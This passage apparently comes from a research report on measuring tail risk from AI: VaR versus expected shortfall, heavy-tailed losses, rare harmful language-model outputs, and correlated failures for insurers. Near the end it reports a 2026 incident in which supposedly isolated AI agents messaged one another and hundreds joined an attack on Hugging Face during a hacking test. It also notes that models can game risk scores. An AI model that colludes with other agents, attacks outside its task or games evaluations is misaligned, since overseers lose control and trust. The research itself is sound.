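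Comparisons by VaR also depend on the confidence level, so whoever chooses the level can choose which risk appears larger. At 95%, the lognormal has a higher VaR than the Pareto with exponent 1.25. At 99% the two look the same, and at 99.9% the Pareto's VaR is two and a half times the lognormal's.

ES handles this example well, but it is hard to estimate. Lowering the exponent from 1.25 to 1.1 raises the 99% VaR by about two-thirds and more than triples the ES, yet 100 recorded losses are too few to tell the two exponents apart. The standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of losses, so with 100 losses an estimate of 1.25 has a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 1.5. Over that interval, the ES ranges from $129 million at 1.5 to infinity at 1.0.

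When the tail exponent is 1 or below, the mean and the ES are infinite, while VaR and exceedance probabilities remain finite. No real loss is infinite, so an analyst could impose a ceiling, but the ceiling then largely determines the mean and the ES. With an exponent of 0.8, a ceiling of $1 trillion gives a mean of $130 million per event, and a ceiling of $100 trillion gives $339 million. An exceedance probability, such as the chance of losing more than $10 billion, is safer to report here because it doesn't depend on the ceiling.

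These tail measures all require a distribution of actual losses. SaferAI's cyber models give only a range of plausible yearly averages, so the $1.7 billion at the top of their range for ransomware with late-2025 AI is not a 95% VaR.

### Borrowed distributions with an added tail

AI has caused too few recorded losses for anyone to fit a distribution to them directly. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing one from a similar process and adding a heavy tail:

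P(L > x) = (1 − ε) × P(ordinary loss > x) + ε × P(extreme loss > x)

Analysts might base the ordinary part of the loss distribution on records of conventional machinery. Experts choose ε, the small probability of an extreme failure, and analysts revise it as they get data on AI. Only the ε term matters for losses far beyond the ordinary range, so doubling ε doubles the chance of every such loss.

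Perrier demonstrates this on a made-up delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. In the warehouse, for instance, AI cuts the average picking time from 10 units to 8, but in 2% of cases Perrier draws the time from a Pareto distribution instead. Perrier simulates the whole business in two ways. One links the distributions for the three stages so that bad outcomes tend to coincide, and the other moves each stage between states such as "operational" and "major failure".

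| Simulation | Mean total | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked distributions, no AI | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Linked distributions, AI at every stage | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Failure states, no AI | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Failure states, AI at every stage | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

When the model uses linked distributions, AI improves the mean and the value at risk (VaR) but worsens the expected shortfall, so a manager who looked only at VaR would conclude that AI had made the business safer. When the model uses failure states, AI worsens all three measures. The direction of the change in VaR therefore depends on how the analyst builds the model.

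These results show how the measures behave but are not evidence about AI, because Perrier chose the inputs and assumed the heavy tails. One input also doesn't work as intended, because the supposedly extreme forecasting errors average about 3.7, while the ordinary errors they replace have a standard deviation of 10 and are typically about 8 in size.

A second paper, *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025), is purely theoretical and describes how a heavy tail might arise. It models an AI system with one fluctuating parameter, such as the resources the system commands or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. Below a critical value of this parameter, the system is stable and the loss is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a new state and the loss grows as a power of the distance past the critical value.

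When the loss grows as a power of the parameter's distance past the critical value, the loss can have a heavier tail than the parameter. If that distance has a Pareto tail with exponent 2.5 and the loss is proportional to its square, the loss has a Pareto tail with exponent 1.25, as in the comparison above. If the parameter follows a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the loss has no Pareto tail.

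Perrier also argues that, for very large losses, the chance of a loss is effectively the chance of crossing the critical value. The theorem holds only if the distance past that value shrinks towards zero as the loss grows, but in the paper's own power-law case the distance increases. The chance of crossing is still an upper limit on the chance of a large loss, so a 1% chance of crossing means at most a 1% chance of a large loss, and possibly far less. That limit could make monitoring useful, but only once someone has identified a real parameter with a critical value.

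### Tails in what language models write

Language model outputs are far easier to measure than losses, so most tests of tail measures on AI concern outputs. Chen and colleagues used VaR and ES to limit toxic language from Meta's openly available Llama 2 7B model. Their method samples answers to a prompt until one has an automatic toxicity score below a cutoff. They used human-rated answers to set the cutoff so that the ES of the human ratings stays below a chosen limit with 95% confidence.

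The method kept expected shortfall (ES) within the limit on prompts held back for testing. But the "human" ratings in this experiment came from an existing toxicity classifier. The guarantee applies only if future prompts resemble those used to set the cutoff. Toxicity scores have a maximum, so their ES cannot be infinite, as it can be for financial losses.

Other tests estimate how often a bad output occurs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put the same 313 harmful requests to five models, without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

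An automatic judge classified answers as harmful or safe, and its errors matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. Errors probably don't explain most of the result, because the same judge flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo 3 7B.

To avoid generating so many answers, the team samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference:

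P(harmful) ≈ average of [P(answer | real model) / P(answer | unsafe model)] × [1 if harmful, 0 if not]

In a hypothetical example, the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimate for the real model is 0.2 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The team matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what a model will do in public use.

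Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate exceedance probabilities for wasteful behaviour, such as the probability that an answer is at least 20,000 tokens long. They start with 1,000 random prompts, keep the tenth that produce the longest answers, generate similar prompts from those, and repeat. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoff for the longest tenth rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, and ordinary sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer on average.

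GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort reached the limit on 1.3% of prompts. Eshra and colleagues built the prompts from random numbers and the vocabulary of a small language model. When they switched to a different vocabulary, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. They therefore present the probabilities as controlled comparisons and warn against reading them as how often a model would reach the limit with real users.

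### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer may test thousands of queries before release and then receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst of the later queries from the worst of the tested ones. For each query they estimate p, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

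ψ = −log(−log p)

They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log P(score > ψ) = c × ψ + b

The method forecasts the worst of n queries by setting the probability on the left to 1/n and solving for ψ. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in a million chance of producing weapons advice, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Written as powers of 10, these chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, which gives about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

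In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a lognormal distribution to all the tested queries, were too low 72% of the time.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors may not matter in practice, because they concern tiny probabilities, and the average error in the probability itself was below two percentage points.

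Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source and never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. The method did worse in an independent test by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), reported in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, which used real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

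Extending a straight line from test scores to rarer prompts can misjudge the risk for two reasons. The true tail may curve away from the line, or the test may lack a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is of that kind, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million prompts from users will contain about 100. Fitting the line differently can't fix this second problem, because the test scores contain no information about the missing kind of prompt.

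Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained small models to make the forecasts fit them better. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. A gentler version of the training reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of three. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply, so they recommend checking the model with measures that were not used in training.

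### From bad outputs to harm

A more accurate probability of bad output is still only one part of a harm estimate:

harmful events per year = queries per year × P(bad output) × P(someone does harm with it)

The losses from harmful events also have a tail. Suppose that a model's outputs lead to 1,000 harmful events a year, with losses that follow the Pareto distribution with exponent 1.25. If expected harm is $10 billion a year, there is a 34% chance that at least one event causes a loss above $1 billion. If the developer makes bad outputs ten times rarer and the number of events falls in proportion, expected harm drops to $1 billion a year and the chance of a billion-dollar event drops to 4%. But the 99% ES per event is still $398 million, because the distribution of losses per event is unchanged.

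The number of events may also fall by less than the number of bad outputs. A person who wants a harmful answer can keep asking, and if each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. At 1 in 100,000, they would need ten times as many attempts for the same chance, which costs more and gives the developer more opportunity to notice. Accidents don't involve this persistence, so a tenfold drop in bad outputs is more likely to mean a tenfold drop in accidents.

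An extreme score on a test of length or toxicity does not imply a large loss. A 20,000-token answer mostly wastes computing power, and an offensive first word may upset one reader. A short, polite and accurate answer about how to spread a pathogen could contribute to an epidemic, but its length and toxicity scores would be unremarkable.

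## Why extreme losses can be missing from the model

Replacing value at risk with expected shortfall doesn't help if the simulation never draws a very large loss. That can happen because the inputs have a maximum, the output is an average rather than a loss, the records behind the inputs are too short, or the model is wrong.

### Inputs with a maximum

In SaferAI's cyber models, Murray and colleagues fit a bounded curve to each expert's answers about a quantity, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack. They chose this family of curves partly because a maximum rules out impossible values. A computer, rather than the expert, sets the minimum and maximum, using whichever values make the curve match the expert's range.

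In the baseline for ransomware against small companies, the average recovery cost is most likely $650,000, with a 5% chance that it is below $0.3 million and a 5% chance that it is above $1.5 million. Fitting the curve to these figures puts the maximum at about $2.2 million. Other curves match the same two 5% points but behave very differently beyond them:

| Curve | Chance of a cost above $2.2 million | Chance of a cost above $10 million |
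|---|---|---|
| Bounded | About 0 | 0 |
| Lognormal | 0.8% | 1 in 60 million |
| Lognormal up to $1.5 million, then Pareto with exponent 1.25 | 3% | 0.5% |

An expert's range alone gives no reason to favour one of these curves over another. The lognormal has no maximum, but it makes a $10 million cost almost as unlikely as the bounded curve does, so removing the maximum is not enough to produce a heavy tail.

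The ceiling matters little in this scenario, because the victims have yearly revenues of $10 million to $50 million and are unlikely to spend $10 million each on recovery. It is more of a concern for sabotage of a large electricity utility, because the damage could spread to everyone who depends on the power supply.

### An average is not a year's loss

SaferAI's charts show the experts' uncertainty about *mean* annual harm but not the chance variation between years. Murray and colleagues mention a two-level simulation that would cover both, in which an outer loop draws the inputs and an inner loop draws the events of a year. They left it out to keep the first version simple.

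For a common crime, the omission may not matter much. The ransomware baseline implies about 128 successful attacks a year. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the yearly total would fall between about 110 and 147 in nine years out of ten, which is a small spread compared with the uncertainty about the average.

The two kinds of result can look very different for a rare attack. Suppose an attack would cost $10 billion and experts consider three values for its yearly probability equally credible: 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%. The mean annual harm is then $10 million, $50 million or $200 million, so a chart of mean harm shows nothing above $200 million. Yet averaged over the three probabilities, the chance of a $10 billion loss next year is 0.9%, and the chance of at least one such loss within ten years is 8%.

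The charted distributions widen as the assumed AI becomes more capable in nearly all nine scenarios, and Murray and colleagues interpret this as an increase in tail risk. But a wider distribution doesn't necessarily have a heavier tail. If every value doubles, the spread doubles but the shape stays the same. To compare shapes, the team subtracted the median from each distribution and divided by the width of its middle half. They did this for small-company ransomware, the one scenario with estimates from both human and simulated experts.

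The human experts' distributions became steadily more heavy-tailed as the assumed capability rose, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen an AI system at the highest level. The simulated experts' distributions showed no clear pattern. Their 95th percentile for total harm is about 17 times the most likely value with late-2025 AI and about 15 times with AI that has saturated the benchmarks.

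Only simulated experts estimated the effect of AI in the other eight scenarios, so those results probably understate how much human specialists would expect the upper tail to grow. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one scenario and nine specialists. Even the tails of the human estimates describe uncertainty about a mean. The team acknowledge that experts find it hard to account for extreme events intuitively when they estimate a mean, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a stated amount.

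### Records that are too short

Historical records could correct the experts' intuitions, but a short record of heavy-tailed losses usually understates their average. Suppose that 999 incidents in 1,000 cost $1 million and the other one costs $10 billion. The true average is about $11 million. An analyst with 100 recorded incidents has a 90% chance of seeing no large one, and will then estimate the average at $1 million. The estimates are right on average only because the remaining 10% of them are at least $101 million.

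The size of this problem depends on the tail exponent. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) covers insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and 24 cyber catastrophes (events that cost at least $1 billion) from the past 30 years. The researchers used the number of victims to estimate the cost of smaller events, and found that a power law was statistically plausible. An event ten times larger was five to seven times less likely, which corresponds to a tail exponent between 0.70 and 0.85.

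At that rate, losses ten times as large are only five to seven times rarer, so each tenfold size band contributes 1.4 to 2 times as much to the average as the band below it. The average is therefore infinite unless something caps the losses.

Other studies of cyber losses have had similar results. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite two with exponents of 0.6 to 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds exponents mostly below 1 for losses between 2008 and 2020, across business sectors and types of risk. With an exponent of 0.7, the average of the recorded losses typically rises about 2.7-fold each time the number of records grows tenfold, so it never converges.

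These exponents are less certain than they look. A common way to estimate one is the Hill estimator, which uses only the k largest losses:

exponent ≈ 1 / [average of ln(loss / smallest of the k losses)]

Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of records, which is 10 to 50 losses out of 1,000 records. An estimate of 0.7 from 50 losses has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.9. With 10 losses, the interval reaches 1.1 and no longer rules out a finite mean.

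A heavy tail doesn't necessarily mean enormous insurance losses. Henderson and colleagues expect an event 100 times as large as the largest of 2020–2024 about once in 206 years. It would cost $100 billion to $250 billion, which they call catastrophic but not extraordinary compared with other kinds of insurance. Their data end in 2024, so the estimate can't reflect how AI has changed cyber crime since then.

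Terrorist attacks have a lighter tail. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) uses an exponent of 2.4 for attacks of exactly a given size, which is equivalent to 1.4 for attacks of at least that size. A tenfold larger attack is then about 25 times rarer, and the mean is finite. The paper counts 994 attacks in 40 years that killed at least ten people. The expected number that killed as many as the attack on New York on September 11, 2001 (about 2,750 people) is:

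994 × (10 / 2,750)^1.4 ≈ 0.38

That gives about a 32% chance of at least one in 40 years. With an exponent of 1.3 the chance would be 49%, and with 1.5 it would be 20%. An earlier calculation for the US Department of Defense put the chance at 23% for 1968 to 2006. According to the 2012 paper, that figure is too low because the calculation fitted one power law to attacks of all sizes, and small attacks don't follow it.

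*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* argues that the worst attacks belong to the same distribution as small ones. It reports that existing models of terrorism wrongly produced a thin tail when its researchers adapted them to predict severity. Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2014) suggests that the frequency of much smaller attacks may therefore give accurate estimates for large ones. Henderson and colleagues reason in the same way about cyber losses. The method is attractive where catastrophes are rare, but it assumes that large and small attacks will continue to come from the same process. If AI gave a few attackers a kind of weapon that earlier ones lacked, past bombings and shootings would be a poor guide to the frequency of the most severe attacks.

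The evidence on epidemics is more disputed. Cirillo and Taleb, in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), concluded from 2,500 years of history that death tolls are "extremely fat-tailed", and Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the tail exponent clearly below 1. The book points out that an epidemic's growth rate can be thin-tailed even when its death toll is not. For example, if an epidemic always has a one-in-five chance of growing another tenfold, the chance of ten such increases in a row is only 1 in 10 million, but the death toll still follows a power law with an exponent of 0.7. A forecast based on the average growth rate would miss that tail.

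The data cover only 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens to COVID-19. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) compares them with artificial data drawn from a lognormal distribution. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) re-analysed the data and found that a power law was possible but that distributions without a fat tail might fit equally well. The record therefore neither establishes an infinite mean nor justifies assuming a thin tail.

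### When the model itself is wrong

All the calculations so far assume that the model is basically right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg dropped that assumption in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about arguments that some catastrophe is extremely unlikely. One of their examples was the claim that a new particle collider could not destroy the Earth. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

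P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report that puts the risk at one in a million gives only P(X | A). Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it is. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The risk is about 11 in a million, and ten of the 11 come from the possibility that the analysts' argument is flawed. If they refined the argument until it gave a risk of one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw would reduce the total much more, to about six in a million.

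Ord and his colleagues cite the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 as an example of such a flaw. The bomb's designers thought that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Widening the ranges of the inputs the designers had considered would not have revealed the missing reaction.

The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), which requires estimating the risk in circumstances that nobody has described. A flawed argument can also overstate the danger. The correction hardly matters when the stated risk is already substantial. Righetti's baseline of a 0.16% yearly chance of a bioterrorist epidemic, for example, would stay at 0.16% under the same two assumptions. The formula matters most for very low estimates, such as a claim that a vetted or internal release adds almost no risk.

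### Can the tail decide everything?

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that rare disasters could dominate any calculation of expected costs and benefits. If researchers know that a quantity follows a normal distribution but have to estimate its spread from a few observations, their forecast has a much heavier tail than the normal distribution, because the spread may be larger than they estimated. Weitzman also assumed that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Combined with the heavy tail, this assumption makes the expected value of protecting future consumption infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

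In a simplified version, an extra dollar is worth four times as much each time people's consumption halves. If each further halving is half as likely as the last, it adds twice as much to the dollar's expected value as the last one did (4 × ½), and the total grows without limit. If each further halving is only an eighth as likely, it adds half as much (4 × ⅛), and the total is finite.

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be heavy enough relative to how fast the value of extra consumption rises as consumption approaches zero. If the tail is thinner, or if the harm of losing everything is large but finite, the expected loss is finite. He also objected that an infinite harm would oblige society to spend without limit to avoid even a tiny chance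 of catastrophe, which nobody does or seems to want.

Nordhaus seems right that the infinite expected loss comes from the assumptions. Weitzman's practical worry still applies, because even a finite expected loss from extreme outcomes can outweigh everything else. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. A yearly chance of one in a million would add $80 billion to expected harm, more than the $67.9 billion that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimated for added cybercrime under public access. At 11 in a million, it would add $880 billion. A disagreement about model error could therefore affect the total more than any measured input in the cyber estimate.

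### Allowing for what the model omits

Analysts can't remove these problems, but they can state the choices they make, including the maximum loss. That maximum should come from a real limit, such as the size of the population or the victims' revenue, and not from a curve fitted to an expert's range. For epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb rescaled death tolls so that the maximum became infinity, fitted a heavy tail to the rescaled values, and converted the result back.

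Experience can also put an upper limit on a probability. If no terrorist causes an epidemic in 50 years, and the yearly chance is constant, that chance is below about 6% with 95% confidence. This limit is far above Righetti's 0.16%, so it rules out only very high estimates. If AI has raised the chance recently, the lack of past epidemics of this kind is even weaker evidence.

When the exponent is uncertain, analysts can report results for several values. This table assumes that every epidemic kills at least 10,000 people, that none kills more than eight billion, and that the yearly chance of one is Righetti's 0.16%:

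| Tail exponent | Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 million | 29,000 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 million | 3,100 |
| 0.9 | 300,000 | 480 |
| 1.25 | 49,000 | 78 |

Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths is close to the average in the row for an exponent of 0.7. Expected deaths differ by a factor of 60 between exponents of 0.5 and 0.9, even though both are below 1. They also depend on the ceiling. At an exponent of 0.7, lowering it from eight billion deaths to one billion cuts the average from 1.9 million to about 1.0 million. Chen and Wang advise analysts who can't exclude an infinite mean to prefer methods based on the ranking of losses over methods based on averages, which is another reason to publish exceedance probabilities alongside expected harm.

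A stress value is an input deliberately set outside the range that experts consider plausible. The number of ransomware attempts is a good candidate because the baseline assumes that human labour limits it. Murray and colleagues estimated that six members of a ten-person gang could make six attempts a week, with each attempt taking one person about five working days. They halved this to about 150 a year because such a small gang would struggle to manage so many attempts, then settled on 200. Even with AI that has saturated the benchmarks, 95% of the simulated values are below about 712.

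AI agents that did the hands-on work could remove the labour limit. With 2,000 attempts per gang and everything else at baseline, expected harm rises from $102 million to about $1 billion a year. The team found no shortage of potential victims, so 2,000 isn't absurd. However, the gangs might face other limits, such as the time needed to negotiate ransoms. A stress value has no probability, so it can't be averaged into the estimate, but it shows how much harm the estimate would leave out if the experts' range were wrong.

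That leaves routes to harm that nobody has modelled. A standard remedy is a leak term, an extra probability that the harm occurs by some other route. For two independent modelled routes with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

If the two modelled routes have probabilities of 2% and 1%, a leak of 0.5% raises the total from 3.0% to 3.5%. If each route has a probability of 0.01%, the same leak raises the total from 0.02% to 0.52%, so nearly all the risk comes from outside the model. Kaplan and Garrick added a row for events nobody had thought of, which served the same purpose as the leak.

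Murray and colleagues acknowledge the importance of a leak term but set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also exclude attacks of an entirely new kind, such as an AI agent using AI worms against self-driving cars, arguing that these probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Such attacks may be a small share of all attacks, but when harm has a heavy tail, a few attacks can cause much of it.

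Any value for the leak is a guess, including zero, which is almost certainly too low. An analyst could use past surprises to make a better guess, for example by going through the 24 cyber catastrophes and counting how many happened in a way that a risk model of the time would have left out.

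## Losses that strike many users of one model together

Even a risk model that included every route to harm could understate the worst year if it treated connected losses as separate accidents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed computers at airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one source causes many losses at once. An AI model could be such a source, because one flaw or one way of misusing it may affect every company that relies on it.

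### The same average, a different worst year

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same AI model and each has a 0.1% chance per year of a serious failure. The average is one failure a year, whether or not the failures are independent. In the table, part of each company's risk comes from a shared flaw that makes all 1,000 fail at once, and the rest comes from independent accidents.

| Share of risk from the shared flaw | Average failures per year | Chance of any failure in a year | 99% VaR | 99% ES | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
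|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63% | 4 | 4.4 | Practically zero |
| 10% | 1 | 59% | 4 | 14 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 39% | 3 | 53 | 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

When failures are independent, three or fewer companies fail in about 98% of years and four or fewer in 99.6%, so the VaR (the loss not exceeded in 99% of years) is 4. When the companies can only fail together, none fail in 999 years out of 1,000 and all 1,000 fail in the other year, so the VaR is zero. The ES, the average loss over the worst 1% of years, is 100, because all 1,000 companies fail in a tenth of those years and none fail in the rest.

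VaR falls as the danger grows because the shared flaw concentrates the same number of failures in fewer years. Once those years are rarer than one in 100, they no longer affect the 99% VaR. An insurer that held just enough money to cover the VaR could pay for four failures in the first case and none in the last, where it could face 1,000.

ES reflects the shared flaw but can miss other differences. Suppose the companies divide evenly among three AI providers, each with an independent 0.1% chance per year of a failure that affects all its customers. A bad year then usually means about 333 failures instead of 1,000, but the 99% ES is still 100 because such years are three times as common. An exceedance probability does show the improvement, as the chance that more than 500 companies fail drops from 0.1% to about 0.0003%.

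Common causes of failure also take away the advantage an insurer usually gains from having many customers. With 10,000 customers and independent failures, the average is 10 failures a year and the 99% VaR is 18, so the insurer needs less than half as much money per customer as it did with 1,000. If all the customers fail together, ten times as many customers means a loss ten times as large.

### How much companies share

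Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have over 80% of the market for selling businesses access to AI models. A change at one of them can reach many customers quickly. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed it a week later because many users found the model sycophantic.

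Companies that choose different providers may still share a weakness. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on, some jailbreaks work on models from every developer, and a single court ruling could make many companies liable. Even a new model with no flaws can cause widespread losses if attackers use it against companies that never bought it. An insurer that knew only which models its customers used would miss that danger.

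A total failure across all users seems unlikely because, as Trout and colleagues point out, most companies that build AI applications keep a second provider's model as a backup, and developers fix flaws quickly. But backups work best against outages. An agent with a subtle flaw may keep producing plausible but wrong answers, so nobody knows to switch.

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence that AI agents can misbehave together. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, whereas a developer who assumed that each agent had an independent 1% chance of misbehaving would have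 expected about 12 to do so.

The count alone doesn't show that the agents influenced one another, since 1,200 agents that each had an independent 58% chance of joining would also produce about 700 attackers. The messages are better evidence, because one agent could use them to spread its plan to the others. The agents were also taking the same test, and METR thinks their main motive was to understand how its scoring worked. Agents at 1,000 different companies would have different tasks and usually no way to exchange messages.

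An insurer also cannot calculate a loss from the number of agents. Insurance losses accumulate only when one cause harms many companies, and in this case hundreds of agents joined an attack on one company.

### Modelling the connection

A copula is a function that combines separate loss distributions into a joint one. Sklar's theorem guarantees that this is always possible:

P(X₁ ≤ x₁, …, Xₙ ≤ xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

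Fᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that company i loses no more than xᵢ, and C is the copula. An analyst can therefore estimate each company's losses and then decide how strongly those losses move together. If the losses are independent, C is the product of these probabilities.

The choice of copula matters most for extreme losses. Suppose two companies' losses have a correlation parameter of 0.5, and the first company has a loss so large that it is expected only once in 1,000 years. The chance that the second has an equally rare loss in the same year is about 5% with a Gaussian copula, which is based on the normal distribution. It is about 26% with a t copula with four degrees of freedom, which makes extremes more likely to coincide. If the losses were independent, it would be 0.1%. Data from ordinary years provide little evidence about which copula is right, because the two differ most in rare,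 extreme years.

Perrier lists both copulas as options for modelling AI and notes that introducing AI can change the connections between parts of a system as well as the parts themselves. For example, a company that replaces two different human teams with one model might have fewer errors overall but more that occur in both places at once.

Copulas describe how losses coincide but not why. Attack trees, which are fault trees for deliberate attacks, can include the cause, because a weakness that many companies share appears as the same step in each company's tree.

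In an invented example, criminals have a 10% chance each year of finding a way to manipulate a widely used model. The attack works only on the 20% of companies that have given the model access to their payments. Each company's annual risk is therefore 2%, and an analyst who treated two companies as independent would put the chance that both suffer losses in the same year at 0.04%. The correct figure is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4%, ten times as high, because the criminals need to find the method only once to attack both. Either calculation gives an average of 20 victims a year among 1,000 companies, but with a shared method there would be about 200 victims in roughly one year out of ten and none in the other years.

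The published AI risk models mostly avoid this problem by estimating averages, which don't depend on whether losses coincide. SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against small companies implies about 128 successful attacks a year and expected harm of about $102 million. Those averages would be the same with 128 successes every year or with 67 in nine years out of ten and 677 in the tenth, when the harm would be about $540 million. Murray and colleagues keep each expert's figures together in their simulation, but this captures links between one expert's opinions, not between attacks.

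*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds up the expected harm from ten types of cyber attack to get its estimate of $67.9 billion a year. The sum is valid even if the same AI model is used in all ten types. However, it does not show how much harm would occur in a year when the model made all ten more successful at once.

### How insurers limit accumulation

Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the danger that one event leads to claims on many policies. They commonly study it by assuming that a disaster has happened and adding up the claims. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, calls its versions of this exercise "realistic disaster scenarios". In the United States, the Federal Insurance Office asks insurers each year to estimate their losses from a specified terrorist attack.

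An insurer can look up which customers are in the area affected by a bomb or a hurricane. For a flaw in an AI model, it would need to know which customers depend on that model, and Trout and colleagues report that nobody tracks this systematically. Suppose 400 of an insurer's customers use the same model, and a flaw leads to claims averaging $2 million. If 5% of them make a claim, the insurer pays $40 million, and if half do, it pays $400 million. The insurer could probably find out how many customers use the model by asking them, but the share that would make a claim is much harder to estimate.

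Policy limits cap the payment to each customer. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Such a limit doesn't restrict how many customers can claim at once, so 400 policies with that limit could still cost $20 billion in the worst case.

The insurance payment can also depend on what counts as one event. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two. A similar dispute could arise over AI if a policy pays up to $10 million per event and the same faulty training data leads to 50 claims of $1 million each. The insurer owes $10 million if the claims count as one event and $50 million if they count as 50, unless the policy also caps the total.

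Exclusions remove a type of loss from a policy. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more for AI agents. An insurer can instead exclude only losses caused by a failure at an AI provider. This more precisely targets losses that strike many customers at once, but it is hard to enforce. An investigator has to establish whether an error came from the provider's model or the customer's setup, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

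Limits and exclusions protect insurers, but customers still bear the uncovered losses. The insurance broker Marsh, which has an interest because it arranges cover for companies, called excluding AI a "backward step". Limits and exclusions also make insurance claims a poor measure of harm, because an analyst who counted only claims after a large AI failure could miss most of the damage.

### The $100 billion scenario

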